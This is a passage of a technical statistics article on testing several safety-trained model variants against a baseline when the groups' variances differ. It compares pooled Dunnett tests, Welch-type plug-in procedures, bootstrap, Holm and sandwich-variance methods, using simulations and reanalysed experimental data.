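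The pooled test would therefore lead a developer to dismiss V1, a recipe that eliminated five-sixths of the failures, because another recipe, V5, failed half the time. Any V5 failure rate between roughly 40 and 60 percent has the same effect. Leaving V5 out of the variance estimate raises V1's t to 3.26, which is significant even at the critical value for five comparisons. V5's own verdict doesn't change, because its 44-point difference from the baseline is very large relative to either standard error.

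Pooling can also produce false positives when scores are pass-or-fail. A variant with the same failure rate as the baseline also has the same variance, so if one is noisy, both are. Suppose the baseline fails on 40 percent of items, four variants fail on only 2 percent, and a fifth still fails on 40 percent. The baseline and the fifth variant each have a variance of 0.24, while the other four have variances of about 0.02, so the average is 0.093. The standard error for the fifth variant is then 0.62 times its correct value, and the chance that it is wrongly declared effective or harmful is about 12 percent, ten times the intended rate.

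### A noisy baseline

When the baseline is the noisy group, the pooled variance is the same as with one noisy variant, but every comparison includes the noisy group. With five quiet variants and r = 3, all five standard errors are 0.68 times their correct values, and each comparison has a false-positive rate of 8.6 percent.

These false positives tend to occur together. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko give the correlation between comparisons when variances differ. When the groups are the same size and the variants have equal variances, the correlation is the baseline's share of the variance of a difference, r²/(1 + r²), which rises from 1/2 at r = 1 to 0.9 at r = 3. At 0.9, the five differences mostly reflect the same error in the baseline's mean, so they tend to be too high or too low together.

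Five independent comparisons, each with an error rate of 8.6 percent, would produce at least one false positive in 36 percent of evaluations. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the figure is about 17 percent, still more than three times the intended 5 percent. Evaluations with any false positives have 2.6 on average, compared with 1.2 when the variances are equal. In about 3 percent of evaluations, all five variants would differ significantly from the baseline in the same direction, although none truly differs. A developer could easily read this as proof that safety training works in general.

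With graded scores, a baseline can have the same mean as its variants but more noise, for example if safety training makes the model's behaviour more uniform without improving it on average. With pass-or-fail scores from single answers, a noisier baseline has a different failure rate from its variants, so their differences are real. Pooling then does harm by overstating how precisely the evaluation has measured those differences. If the baseline fails on 40 percent of items and all five variants fail on 2 percent, the intervals are only about two-thirds as wide as they should be.

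### Unequal group sizes

The formulas above assume that all groups have the same number of scores. If sizes differ, the pooled variance gives more weight to larger groups. A small noisy group adds little to the pooled variance, so the standard error of its comparison is much too small given how uncertain its mean is. A large noisy group accounts for most of the pooled variance, which can make even its own comparison too strict.

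In *Extensions of Multiple Contrast Tests*, Hasler (2009) measured these effects in simulations with 100,000 runs per setting. All groups had the same true mean. The last group had a standard deviation of 50 and the others had 10, so r was 5. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only scores above the baseline's, and their intended familywise error rate was 5 percent.

Hasler also repeated the simulations with one quiet variant's mean far above the baseline's and counted errors only in the remaining comparisons. The table shows both sets of results for the pooled test. The factors in the second column follow from the group sizes and standard deviations.

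| Scores per group (baseline first, noisy variant last) | Noisy comparison: standard error relative to correct value | Familywise error rate | Rate with one quiet comparison set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.83 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 13, 13, 4 | 0.44 | 20.8% | 20.7% |
| 4, 13, 13 | 1.32 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.67 | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 6 | 0.47 | 16.2% | 16.2% |
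| 6, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0.82 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10, 10, 10, all equally noisy | 1.00 | 4.9% | 2.8% |

When all three groups are equally noisy, leaving out one of the two comparisons lowers the error rate from 4.9 to 2.8 percent, because each comparison produces a similar share of the errors. When one variant is noisy, leaving out the quiet variant's comparison barely changes the error rate, because nearly all the false positives come from the noisy variant, as the formulas predict.

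In the design with five groups and a small baseline, the pooled test has a familywise error rate of exactly 5.0 percent. But the noisy variant accounts for all of that error, and the standard errors of the quiet comparisons are about 2.5 times too large. Reporting only the familywise error rate from a simulation can therefore hide both problems. In all of Hasler's designs, a version of the test with separate variances kept the rate close to 5 percent.

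Statisticians often recommend giving the baseline more scores than each variant, because it takes part in every comparison. Under pooling, this makes a false positive for a noisy variant more likely. Suppose the baseline has 100 scores, each of five variants has 50, and one of those variants has r = 3. The pooled standard error for that variant's comparison is 0.58 times the correct value, compared with 0.68 when all groups are the same size. At the critical value of 2.546 that Ivanchenko and Yamnenko give for a baseline twice the size of each variant, the comparison's false-positive rate is about 14 percent.

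Liu (2025), in the thesis *The Performance of Robust Procedures for Multiple Comparison Tests under Heteroscedasticity*, found an error of similar size in simulations with three groups and 5,000 runs per condition. The most extreme condition used standard deviations of 1, 4 and 16, which Liu calls variances but treats as standard deviations in the calculations. With 50 scores for the quiet baseline and 30 for each variant, the pooled tests' false-positive rate for the noisiest variant exceeded 13 percent. With equal group sizes, it reached about 7.5 percent, and increasing the scores per group from 10 to 50 did not solve the problem. The rate for the quieter variant fell as the noise ratio grew.

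Liu's worst results occurred when the baseline was both the smallest and the noisiest group. With 10 scores for the baseline and 30 for each variant, the false-positive rate of individual comparisons rose above 20 percent. With 10 for the baseline and 30 and 50 for the variants, it exceeded 40 percent. A developer could create such a design by reusing baseline scores from an old, short evaluation and running each new variant on more items.

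Group size also matters in tests that compare all pairs of groups, not just each group with a baseline. Herberich, Sikorski and Hothorn (2010), in *A Robust Procedure for Comparing Multiple Means under Heteroscedasticity in Unbalanced Designs*, simulated a pooled test of this kind with four groups. The test gave too many false positives when the smaller groups were noisier and too few when the larger groups were. The same pattern appeared with skewed scores.

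One simulation agrees only partly with the other evidence. Hothorn and Kluxen (2019), in *Robust multiple comparisons against a control group with application in toxicology*, compared three dose groups with a control, using ten scores per group, and increased the variance of the highest dose up to fourfold. The pooled test's familywise error rate fell from 5 to 3 percent, whereas the formulas predict that it would stay at about 5 percent or rise slightly. With 20 control scores, the rate rose from 4 to 6 percent, which does agree with the other evidence. A fourfold variance is only r = 2, and with four groups the effect on the familywise rate is small in either direction, so this result is weak evidence against Hasler's larger distortions at r = 5.

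### Verdicts that changed in real data

Hasler reanalysed a study that tested whether a compound given to pregnant mice lowered the average birth weight of their litters. The mice received a dose of 5, 50 or 500, or none. The variance was 7.3 in the control group, 25.9 at the low dose, 14.2 at the middle dose and 29.2 at the high dose. The groups were similar in size, with 17 to 20 litters each.

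| Dose | Mean weight (control: 32.3) | Adjusted p-value, pooled variance | Adjusted p-value, separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.3 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 29.9 | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| 500 | 29.7 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Dose 50 is significant with separate variances but not with the pooled variance, because pooling adds noise from the other two doses to its standard error. The standard error of the difference in means is 1.41 with pooling and 1.07 without. (Hasler tested ratios of means instead of differences, but the variances enter in much the same way.) For dose 500, the noisiest group, the p-value is lower with pooling. Both changes match the predicted pattern, even though the largest noise ratio in this dataset is only 2.

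Hothorn and Kluxen describe a more dramatic case from a 13-week study of rats given sodium dichromate. For the enzyme creatine kinase, a few extreme values in the groups at doses 62.5 and 1000 greatly increased the pooled variance. The group at dose 250 had no extreme values and was not obviously noisier than the control, but its adjusted p-value was 0.437 in the standard test, compared with 0.010 to 0.027 in three robust alternatives.

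This case shows less clearly how much harm pooling does by itself, because the three alternatives also handle skewed data and outliers differently, which may account for some of the gap. The mouse data give a cleaner comparison because both columns of p-values use the same means.

Herberich and colleagues likewise found changes in both directions when they reanalysed the fatty acids of several lineages of a soil bacterium. Some pairs that differed significantly under pooling no longer did once the test allowed for unequal variances, and other pairs became significant.

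### The critical value hardly changes

Unequal variances also change the correlations used to compute the critical value, but correcting the critical value alone would achieve very little. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko computed the critical value for five variants whose variances were 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 times the baseline's, with equal group sizes. In large samples it rises from 2.511 to 2.551, an increase of 1.6 percent. In the same case, pooling makes the standard error of the least noisy variant's comparison 34 percent too large.

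Unequal variances cannot raise this critical value above 2.569, the limit for uncorrelated comparisons. They can lower it by more than they can raise it. With a noisy baseline and a correlation of 0.9, it would be below 2.41, so the standard test's 2.511 would be slightly too strict. This offsets only a small part of the error in the standard errors.

In small samples, the degrees of freedom are another source of error. The noisy group contributes most of the pooled variance, so the estimate depends largely on that group's scores. With five variants and r = 3, the effective degrees of freedom are about 38 percent of the nominal number. For groups of 50 scores, this means about 112 instead of 294, which barely changes the critical value. For groups of six, it means about 11 instead of 30, which raises the appropriate critical value from 2.66 to about 2.93. Adjusting the critical value would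 not correct the t statistics, which would still be 2.29 instead of 3.50 for V1 and 3.27 instead of 2.24 for V5.

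## Giving each comparison its own variance: Welch-type versions of the test

The pooled test's standard errors are wrong because they include noise from groups outside the comparison. A Welch-type test estimates the noise in each comparison from only the variant and the baseline. Bernard Welch devised the method for a single pair of groups in the 1930s. With several variants, the test also needs critical values that limit the familywise error rate, and statisticians have proposed several ways to find them. The plug-in procedure, which Mario Hasler and Ludwig Hothorn published in 2008, has performed among the best in simulations.

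### The plug-in procedure step by step

1. For each variant i, subtract the baseline's mean score from the variant's mean score.
2. Compute the sample variance of every group separately: s₀² for the baseline and sᵢ² for variant i.
3. Compute the standard error of the difference, √(sᵢ²/nᵢ + s₀²/n₀).
4. Divide the difference by its standard error to get tᵢ.
5. Compute the degrees of freedom of this comparison with the Welch-Satterthwaite formula:

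νᵢ = (sᵢ²/nᵢ + s₀²/n₀)² / [sᵢ⁴/(nᵢ²(nᵢ − 1)) + s₀⁴/(n₀²(n₀ − 1))]

6. Estimate the correlation between every two comparisons:

ρᵢⱼ = (s₀²/n₀) / √[(sᵢ²/nᵢ + s₀²/n₀)(sⱼ²/nⱼ + s₀²/n₀)]

7. Find the critical value cᵢ from the multivariate t distribution with k dimensions, νᵢ degrees of freedom and the correlations from step 6. The difference is significant if tᵢ, ignoring its sign, exceeds cᵢ. The matching interval is the difference ± cᵢ × its standard error.

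The true correlations depend on the true variances, which are unknown, so the procedure uses the sample variances instead. If all the variances are equal, the formula in step 6 reduces to the one that uses only group sizes. Step 7 requires numerical integration, which Hasler did with the R package mvtnorm. The critical values differ between comparisons because the degrees of freedom differ.

### Where the degrees of freedom come from

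A sample variance from n normally distributed scores is itself uncertain: its variance is 2σ⁴/(n − 1). The squared standard error in step 3 adds two such estimates, each divided by its group size, so its variance is

2σᵢ⁴/(nᵢ²(nᵢ − 1)) + 2σ₀⁴/(n₀²(n₀ − 1)).

An ordinary variance estimate with mean m and ν degrees of freedom has a variance of 2m²/ν. Welch and, later, Franklin Satterthwaite chose the ν that makes this equal to the variance of the comparison's estimated squared standard error. Solving for ν and replacing the true variances with the sample variances gives the formula in step 5.

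When both groups have n scores and one is r times as noisy as the other, the formula simplifies to

ν = (n − 1)(1 + r²)² / (1 + r⁴).

With 50 scores per group, ν is 98 at r = 1 and about 60 at r = 3. It approaches 49 as r grows, because nearly all the uncertainty in the standard error then comes from the noisy group's 50 scores. For groups of any size, ν is at least the smaller group's n − 1 and at most the two groups' total degrees of freedom.

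The derivation assumes normal scores, and safety scores with a few catastrophic failures are far from normal. If a variant usually scores around 80 but gets 0 on 6 percent of items, as in the earlier example of graded scores, its sample variance depends heavily on how many failures the sample happens to include. With 50 items, that variance estimate is only about as reliable as one from 13 normal scores, so the formula greatly overstates the degrees of freedom. Adding items helps, but switching to a different Welch-type version does not, because all of them start from the same sample variances.

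### The five variants with separate variances

In the running example, each group has 50 scores. The standard deviation is 30 for V5 and 10 for the baseline and the other variants.

| Variant | Difference | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | t | Critical value | Adjusted 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | −7 | 2.00 | 98 | −3.50 | 2.57 | −12.1 to −1.9 | significantly lower |
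| V2, V3, V4 | 0 | 2.00 | 98 | 0 | 2.57 | −5.1 to 5.1 | no significant difference |
| V5 | +10 | 4.47 | 60 | 2.24 | 2.60 | −1.6 to 21.6 | no significant difference |

Both of the pooled test's doubtful results change: V1's harm to safety is significant again, and V5's improvement no longer is. V5 may still be better than the baseline, since its p-value would be 0.029 without correction for multiple comparisons. But this test would detect a true improvement of 10 points only about 36 percent of the time, so the evaluation is too small to tell whether V5 is better.

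V5's noise now has almost no effect on the results of the other comparisons. It no longer enters their t statistics or degrees of freedom, and affects them only through the critical value. As V5 gets noisier, the baseline's error makes up a smaller share of the error in V5's difference from the baseline, so the correlation between V5's comparison and each of the others falls from 0.5 to 0.22. Less correlated comparisons need a slightly higher critical value. For V1 it rises from 2.55 to 2.57, which raises the difference needed for significance from 5.11 to 5.15 points. In the pooled test, the same noise raised the needed difference from 5.1 to 7.7 points.

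Even extreme noise in V5 would raise the critical value only slightly further. The correlation cannot fall below zero, and at zero the large-sample critical value for five comparisons is about 2.534, compared with 2.511 when all groups are equally noisy.

A noisy baseline still affects every result, as it should, because every comparison uses it. If the baseline had a standard deviation of 30 and all five variants had 10, every standard error would be 4.47 points and V1's t would be only −1.57. No choice of test can make up for a badly measured baseline, although the plug-in procedure recovers a little power because the correlations rise to 0.9 and the large-sample critical value falls to about 2.27.

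Hasler reanalysed a mouse experiment to test whether each dose of hydroquinone caused less than half as much chromosome damage as cyclophosphamide, a known mutagen. The cyclophosphamide group, which was used in every comparison, had only four animals and a standard deviation of 8.9, while the other groups' standard deviations ranged from 1.1 to 4.1. For the lowest dose, the adjusted p-value was 0.0002 with a pooled variance and 0.0225 with the plug-in procedure. Both results were significant, but pooling made the evidence look far stronger than it was.

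### Why every version is an approximation

The standard test has an exact critical value because all its t statistics share the same s. In a Welch-type test, each denominator combines two sample variances whose relative weights depend on the unknown true variances, so even a single comparison does not exactly follow a t distribution. Statisticians call this the Behrens-Fisher problem.

With several comparisons, the baseline's sample variance appears in the denominator of every t statistic. If it is too small by chance, all the statistics become too large together. Hasler concludes that their joint distribution is unknown and that any procedure has to approximate it. Ivanchenko and Yamnenko reduce the critical-value integral to a few dimensions for many designs, but they find that the reduction fails when each group has its own variance estimate.

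The plug-in procedure avoids the problem by using one comparison's degrees of freedom for all k statistics when it computes that comparison's critical value. This is wrong whenever the degrees of freedom differ, but the error matters only in small samples. With hundreds of scores per group, the sample variances are close to the true ones, the t statistics are close to jointly normal, and all methods that estimate the correlations from the data give nearly the same answer.

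### How the versions differ

Paul Games and John Howell published a Welch-type test for all pairs of groups in 1976. Dunnett proposed two more, T3 and C, in 1980. Ajit Tamhane and Brent Logan suggested averaging both the degrees of freedom and the correlations in 2004. The two most recent methods use simulation. Tamhane and Xi simulate the denominators in *Multiplicity adjustments for the Dunnett procedure under heteroscedasticity* (2023), and Alver and Zhang simulate the whole test in *Multiple Comparisons of Treatment vs Control Under Unequal Variances Using Parametric Bootstrap* (2024).

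All of these versions use the same t statistics. They differ in how they find the critical values.

| Version | Degrees of freedom | Correlations between comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Games-Howell type | Welch-Satterthwaite, separate for each comparison | as if all variances were equal |
| Dunnett's T3 | Welch-Satterthwaite, separate for each comparison | zero |
| Dunnett's C | each group's own n − 1; the critical value is a weighted average of two | as if all variances were equal |
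| Tamhane and Logan's averaging | one average for all comparisons | one average for all pairs of comparisons |
| Hasler and Hothorn's plug-in | Welch-Satterthwaite, separate for each comparison | estimated from the sample variances |
| Tamhane and Xi | replaced by simulated, correlated denominators | shared baseline variance included in the simulation |
| Alver and Zhang's bootstrap | replaced by simulated means and variances | included in the simulation |

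A correlation of zero gives the highest two-sided critical value, so T3 is conservative by design. The difference is small if the test covers only comparisons with the baseline: for five comparisons, the large-sample critical value is 2.57, compared with 2.53 for the plug-in procedure in the running example. But the R function that *Dunnett's T3 Test* documents compares all pairs. If a developer runs it unchanged on six groups, it corrects for 15 comparisons, ten of which don't involve the baseline, and the critical value rises to about 2.93.

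GraphPad, the maker of the statistics program Prism, recommends T3 for groups smaller than 50 and Games-Howell for larger ones. This is reasonable for comparing all pairs, but neither test is designed for comparisons with one baseline. Liu simulated 51 conditions with three groups and found that Dunnett's test with the plug-in procedure offered one of the best balances between power and false positives, while Games-Howell limited false positives but had less power. This may be partly because Games-Howell corrects for three comparisons and Dunnett's test for only two.

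Averaging the degrees of freedom is the riskiest choice when one group is both small and noisy. Hasler reports the degrees of freedom from one simulated dataset with groups of 13, 13 and 4 scores. The group of four was five times as noisy as the others. The comparison between the two quiet groups had 23.7 degrees of freedom, the two comparisons with the noisy group had about 3.2 each, and the average was 10. An ordinary two-sided t test has a critical value of 2.23 at 10 degrees of freedom, but it should be about 3.1 at 3.2. Averaging therefore makes the test too lenient for comparisons with the noisy group and too strict for the comparison between the quiet ones. Pooling has the same effect, but stronger.

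An even simpler option is to use the smallest degrees of freedom for every comparison. This protects against false positives, but one small, noisy variant can raise the threshold for all the others. *A multiple comparison procedure for dose-finding trials with subpopulations* discusses this option alongside separate degrees of freedom for each comparison and a plain normal approximation.

### Error rates in simulations

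Hasler simulated three Welch-type versions alongside the pooled test. The next table shows their familywise error rates for one-sided comparisons with a baseline. The intended rate is 5 percent. In all but the last two rows, the last variant is again five times as noisy as every other group.

| Scores per group (baseline first) | Plug-in | Games-Howell type | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
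| 4, 13, 13 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| 13, 13, 4 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 6, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 6 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 10, 10, 10, all equally noisy | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, all equally noisy | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The Games-Howell type does worst when the baseline is the smallest group. With 4, 13 and 13 scores, the equal-variance formula gives a correlation of 0.76 between the two comparisons, but the true value is 0.30. The test therefore overestimates how often false positives coincide, which makes its critical value too low. Averaging does worst with 13, 13 and 4 scores, because it gives the noisy variant far too many degrees of freedom.

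Hasler also tested four other sets of comparisons, such as all pairs and trends across doses. Over all five sets, the error rate ranged from 4.7 to 5.5 percent for the plug-in procedure, from 3.4 to 6.2 percent for the Games-Howell type and from 3.6 to 7.8 percent for averaging. The lowest rates came from sets that don't compare every group with one baseline, so they aren't evidence that the Games-Howell and averaging versions would be too strict in a test of safety-trained variants.

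The plug-in procedure also controlled the error rate when one variant truly differed from the baseline. The error rate among the other comparisons was 2.6 to 2.7 percent with three groups and 3.9 to 4.3 percent with five. Some groups had as few as four scores, so the result is reassuring for developers who have only a few retrained models per recipe, although all the scores were normally distributed.

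Tamhane and Xi report that their simulated critical values control the familywise error rate more accurately than the existing methods they tested, some of which were too strict and others too lenient. In designs like Hasler's, the simulated values can improve little on the plug-in procedure, because its error rate is always within about half a percentage point of the target.

### The parametric bootstrap

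Alver and Zhang avoid the unknown joint distribution by simulating it. Their parametric bootstrap works as follows:

1. Compute the Welch-type t statistic for each variant from the real data.
2. For every group, draw a simulated mean from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance s²/n. Draw a simulated variance by multiplying s²/(n − 1) by a random value from the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
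3. Compute all k t statistics from the simulated means and variances, and keep the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The value that 5 percent of these maxima exceed is the critical value.

Every simulated group has the same true mean, so the maxima show how large the biggest t statistic can get by chance alone. The simulation reproduces the shared baseline and the unequal variances without a formula for either. A reader can run it on any published table that gives the size, mean and variance of each group.

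Alver and Zhang tested the method with six groups, four sets of group sizes from 3 to 20, and six patterns of variances. Its error rate stayed between 3.6 and 5.9 percent, while the pooled test's ranged from 0.04 to 14 percent. Each rate comes from 2,500 simulated datasets, so chance could move it by almost a percentage point either way.

Halder, Mondal and Kumar (2025), in *Testing Against Tree Ordered Alternatives in One-way ANOVA*, found the bootstrap slightly too strict in very small samples. Its error rate ranged from 4.0 to 5.6 percent with three groups of five scores, and stayed within 0.3 points of 5 percent with groups of 10 to 25. Their own one-sided version, which bootstraps the largest positive t statistic, had an error rate between 4.8 and 5.3 percent in the smallest groups and had more power. It has more power partly because it tests for differences in only one direction, so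 a one-sided test for improvement could not have detected V1's harm to safety.

A weakness of the bootstrap here is that all comparisons share a single critical value. This is harmless in the running example, because that value would lie between V1's 2.57 and V5's 2.60. Alver and Zhang's own example shows that it can be harmful in very small samples. They compared the iron content of seawater at five depths with that at the surface, using three samples from most depths.

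| Depth | Difference from surface (mg per litre) | Adjusted 95% interval, pooled variance | Adjusted 95% interval, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | −0.003 | −0.051 to 0.045 | −0.032 to 0.026 |
| 30 feet | 0.003 | −0.045 to 0.050 | −0.010 to 0.015 |
| 40 feet | 0.066 | 0.018 to 0.114 | −0.081 to 0.213 |
| 50 feet | 0.061 | 0.013 to 0.108 | 0.010 to 0.112 |
| 100 feet | 0.163 | 0.120 to 0.205 | 0.099 to 0.226 |

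The samples from 40 feet were by far the noisiest. Their difference from the surface was significant in the pooled test (p = 0.007) but not in the bootstrap (p = 0.32). At 30 feet, where the samples were very consistent, the bootstrap interval was a quarter as wide as the pooled one. Using a separate variance for each comparison should produce both changes.

But the bootstrap intervals all extend about 6.2 standard errors in each direction, which is too far for some depths and not far enough for others. Even a Bonferroni correction needs only 4.6 standard errors at 30 feet, where the comparison has about 4 degrees of freedom. At 40 feet, with about 2 degrees of freedom, it needs 9.9. The depths with few degrees of freedom have raised the threshold for the rest. So with three scores per group, the noisy groups still affect the quiet ones, and a version with a separate critical value for each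 comparison limits this effect better.

A bootstrap that simulates normal scores still needs roughly normal data. Halder and colleagues tried their tests on five other distributions. The tests controlled the error rate for three, but not for exponential scores, which are strongly skewed, or for a mixture of a low-variance and a high-variance normal distribution. The mixture is more worrying because it resembles a variant that behaves consistently on most prompts and erratically on the rest.

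A developer may also want to adjust for a property of the items, such as prompt length. *Unlocking Insights* (Becher, Hothorn and Konietschke, 2024) extends this kind of test to data with such covariates and unequal variances. It gives a multivariate t approximation for small samples and a wild bootstrap, which resamples the residuals and so allows each observation to have its own variance.

### The cost when all groups are equally noisy

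If the true variances are equal, estimating them separately loses degrees of freedom that pooling would provide. The table shows the effect for five variants. The value for 8 degrees of freedom comes from Berry College's *Critical Values of the Dunnett Test* (2015), and the others are interpolated from Ivanchenko and Yamnenko's values.

| Scores per group | Pooled: degrees of freedom | Pooled: critical value | Separate: degrees of freedom | Separate: critical value | Increase |
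|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 2.70 | 8 | 3.13 | 16% |
| 10 | 54 | 2.59 | 18 | 2.76 | 7% |
| 50 | 294 | 2.53 | 98 | 2.55 | 1% |

If the pooled test would detect a given difference 84 percent of the time, the Welch-type test would detect it roughly 70 percent of the time with 5 scores per group, 80 percent with 10, and 83 percent with 50. In Hasler's simulations of one-sided tests with three and five groups, the plug-in procedure likewise lost negligible power with 10 scores per group and more with 5.

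An evaluation with 50 or more items can therefore use separate variances by default. Testing for unequal variances first would have almost no benefit at that size, and in small samples the test would often fail to detect them. The choice is harder for a developer who has five retrained models per recipe, because using separate variances then loses substantial power if the recipes are equally noisy.

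A compromise is to pool only the groups that share a variance. In simulations with six groups, *Multiple Contrast Tests in the Presence of Partial Heteroskedasticity* (2025) found that this partial pooling always had more power than the plug-in procedure, by up to 10 percentage points. With six scores per group and one noisy variant, pooling the baseline and the four quiet variants gives 25 degrees of freedom instead of 10, which lowers the critical value for the quiet comparisons from about 2.99 to 2.69. Before seeing the scores, the developer must have a reason to group the variants this way, for example that one recipe uses reinforcement learning and the others do not. Choosing the groups by their sample variances would pool those whose scores happened to vary little, and so underestimate their variance.

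Ignoring unequal variances can also reduce power. In the same simulations, the fully pooled test had very low power when the baseline had the lowest variance, because the variants' noise inflated the variance estimate used for the baseline in every comparison.

### Holm's correction as a simple fallback

A developer without software for the plug-in procedure can run an ordinary Welch test of each variant against the baseline and apply Holm's correction to the p-values. With five variants, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/5 = 0.01. If it is, the next smallest must be at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125, then 0.05/3, and so on. The first p-value above its threshold and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

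In the running example, V1 has a p-value of about 0.0007 and passes the first step. V5's p-value of 0.029 is above 0.0125, so the procedure stops there. The verdicts match those of the plug-in procedure.

Holm's correction avoids the difficulties above because it does not need the joint distribution of the test statistics. It uses the fact that the probability of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) shows for the Bonferroni correction that this holds however the tests depend on one another. The individual Welch tests are still approximate, so Holm's method cannot correct a p-value that is wrong because the samples are very small or very skewed.

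Holm's method loses some power by ignoring the correlations. *Multiple testing* (2026) warns that the method has low power for comparing all pairs of groups, because those comparisons depend on one another. For comparisons with a single baseline, the loss is usually small. In the running example, Holm's large-sample threshold at the first step is 2.58, compared with 2.53 for the plug-in procedure. At 8 degrees of freedom and equal variances, the thresholds are 3.36 and 3.13. The gap is widest when the baseline is noisy, and at r = 3 the plug-in threshold is only 2.27. Holm's threshold can also be the lower of the two. In the running example, once one variant has passed, the large-sample threshold for the next falls to 2.50, while the plug-in threshold stays at 2.53.

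The larger drawback of Holm's method is that it lacks useful simultaneous confidence intervals. Hasler notes that this is because its thresholds depend on which other variants have passed. A developer who needs to show how much worse V1 could be, or how large an improvement in V2 the evaluation could have missed, can use plain Bonferroni intervals instead. For V1, the critical value is 2.63 at 98 degrees of freedom and the interval runs from −12.3 to −1.7, only slightly wider than the plug-in interval. With Bonferroni, V5's noise doesn't affect the other verdicts, because V5 matters to them only by counting as one of the five comparisons.

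## Sandwich variances, and how they compare with Welch-type tests at small and large samples

A sandwich variance is another way to give each comparison a standard error that reflects only its own two groups. It comes from regression analysis, and economists usually call the result a robust standard error. When the groups are separate, these standard errors are nearly the same as those of a Welch-type test. The two methods differ in their critical values, because the usual sandwich test does not adjust for how few scores a noisy group has. This makes little difference with 50 scores per group, but with 5 or 10 the test too often finds a difference between a noisy variant and the baseline when there is none.

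### From squared residuals to a standard error

A regression can describe an evaluation by treating every score as its group's true mean plus an error. Lecture slides from Northwestern University (2021) present the comparison of two means with unequal variances in this way, as a regression with a single yes-or-no predictor. The estimated coefficients are then the group means, and their covariance matrix is

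(XᵀX)⁻¹ · XᵀΦX · (XᵀX)⁻¹.

Here X records which group each score belongs to, and Φ holds the error variance of each score. The estimate is called a sandwich because the same matrix appears on both sides of the term containing Φ. The pooled test assumes that all the variances in Φ are equal. The sandwich estimate replaces each of them with a squared residual, the squared distance between a score and its group's mean. One squared residual is a very poor estimate of a variance, but the middle term adds up the squared residuals of a whole group, so their errors largely cancel.

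With separate groups, the matrices reduce to one short calculation per group. The bread contributes a factor of 1/n on each side, and the filling is the group's sum of squared residuals, (n − 1)s². The estimated variance of the group's mean is therefore

(1/n) × (n − 1)s² × (1/n) = (n − 1)s²/n².

Statisticians call this version HC0, where HC stands for "heteroscedasticity-consistent". It is slightly too small because each score pulls its group's mean towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. The strength of this pull is the score's leverage. *On the behavior of multiple comparison procedures in complex parametric designs* (Herberich, 2012) points out that leverage in a comparison of group means is 1/n, where n is the group size. A squared residual is then (1 − 1/n)σ² on average instead of σ².

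Later versions correct for this in different ways:

| Version | Correction to each squared residual | Estimated variance of a group mean | Standard error relative to Welch's, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC0 | none | (n − 1)s²/n² | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| HC2 | divide by 1 − 1/n | s²/n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HC3 | divide by (1 − 1/n)² | s²/(n − 1) | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

HC2 removes the bias exactly and gives the same standard error as a Welch-type test. HC3 makes a larger correction by dividing each residual by 1 − 1/n, which gives the distance between a score and the mean of the other scores in its group. This is the idea behind the jackknife, a method that leaves out one observation at a time. For example, the scores 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 have a mean of 80 and squared residuals that add up to 250, so the estimated variance of the mean is 10 under HC0, 12.5 under HC2 and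 15.6 under HC3. The highest score has a residual of 10 points and is 12.5 points above the mean of the other four.

HC1 multiplies every squared residual by the same factor, N/(N − k − 1). It equals HC2 when all groups are the same size. If the groups have 10, 30 and 50 scores, the factor is 1.03, but removing the bias in the group of 10 requires a factor of 1.11. HC1 therefore does not remove most of the bias in the smallest group, where the bias is largest.

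Herberich also tested a version called HC4, which raises 1 − 1/n to a power that depends on how small a group is compared with the average. With equal groups the power is 1, so HC4 is the same as HC2. In Herberich's unequal designs the power ranged from about 0.8 to 1.25, and HC4's error rates were always further from the intended 5 percent than HC3's. HC4 therefore offers little benefit in an evaluation whose groups are similar in size.

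### How the estimate enters the test

The sandwich estimate gets its critical value from the maximum-t test. Torsten Hothorn, Frank Bretz and Peter Westfall published its general form in 2008, and it works as follows:

1. Estimate each group's mean and, with one of the HC versions, the variance of that mean.
2. Add the variant's and the baseline's estimated variances to get the variance of their difference. The covariance of two differences is the baseline's estimated variance.
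3. Divide each difference by its standard error to get t, and compute the correlations from the variances and covariances.
4. Find one value c that the largest of the k statistics, ignoring signs, exceeds with a probability of 5 percent when no variant differs from the baseline.

With HC2, the first three steps give exactly the t statistics and correlations of the plug-in procedure. The two methods differ in the last step, where the theory uses a normal distribution, which is right only for large samples. Software usually replaces it with a t distribution with N − k − 1 degrees of freedom, which would be right if all groups had the same variance. All comparisons therefore get the same critical value, while the plug-in procedure gives each comparison its own degrees of freedom.

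Herberich and colleagues print the output for one of their fatty acid datasets, in which every interval extends 2.89 standard errors either way. The lineage PE5 differed from PE3 by 0.084, with a standard error of 0.034 and an adjusted p-value of 0.13. Its difference from PE4 was smaller, at 0.072, but had a standard error of only 0.020 and an adjusted p-value of 0.006. The difference from PE3 had been significant under the test that assumes equal variances. The main purpose of HC3 is to keep low-variance groups from shrinking the standard error for a noisy one, and it does so here. But every interval uses the same multiplier, 2.89, even though some of the standard errors are less certain than others.

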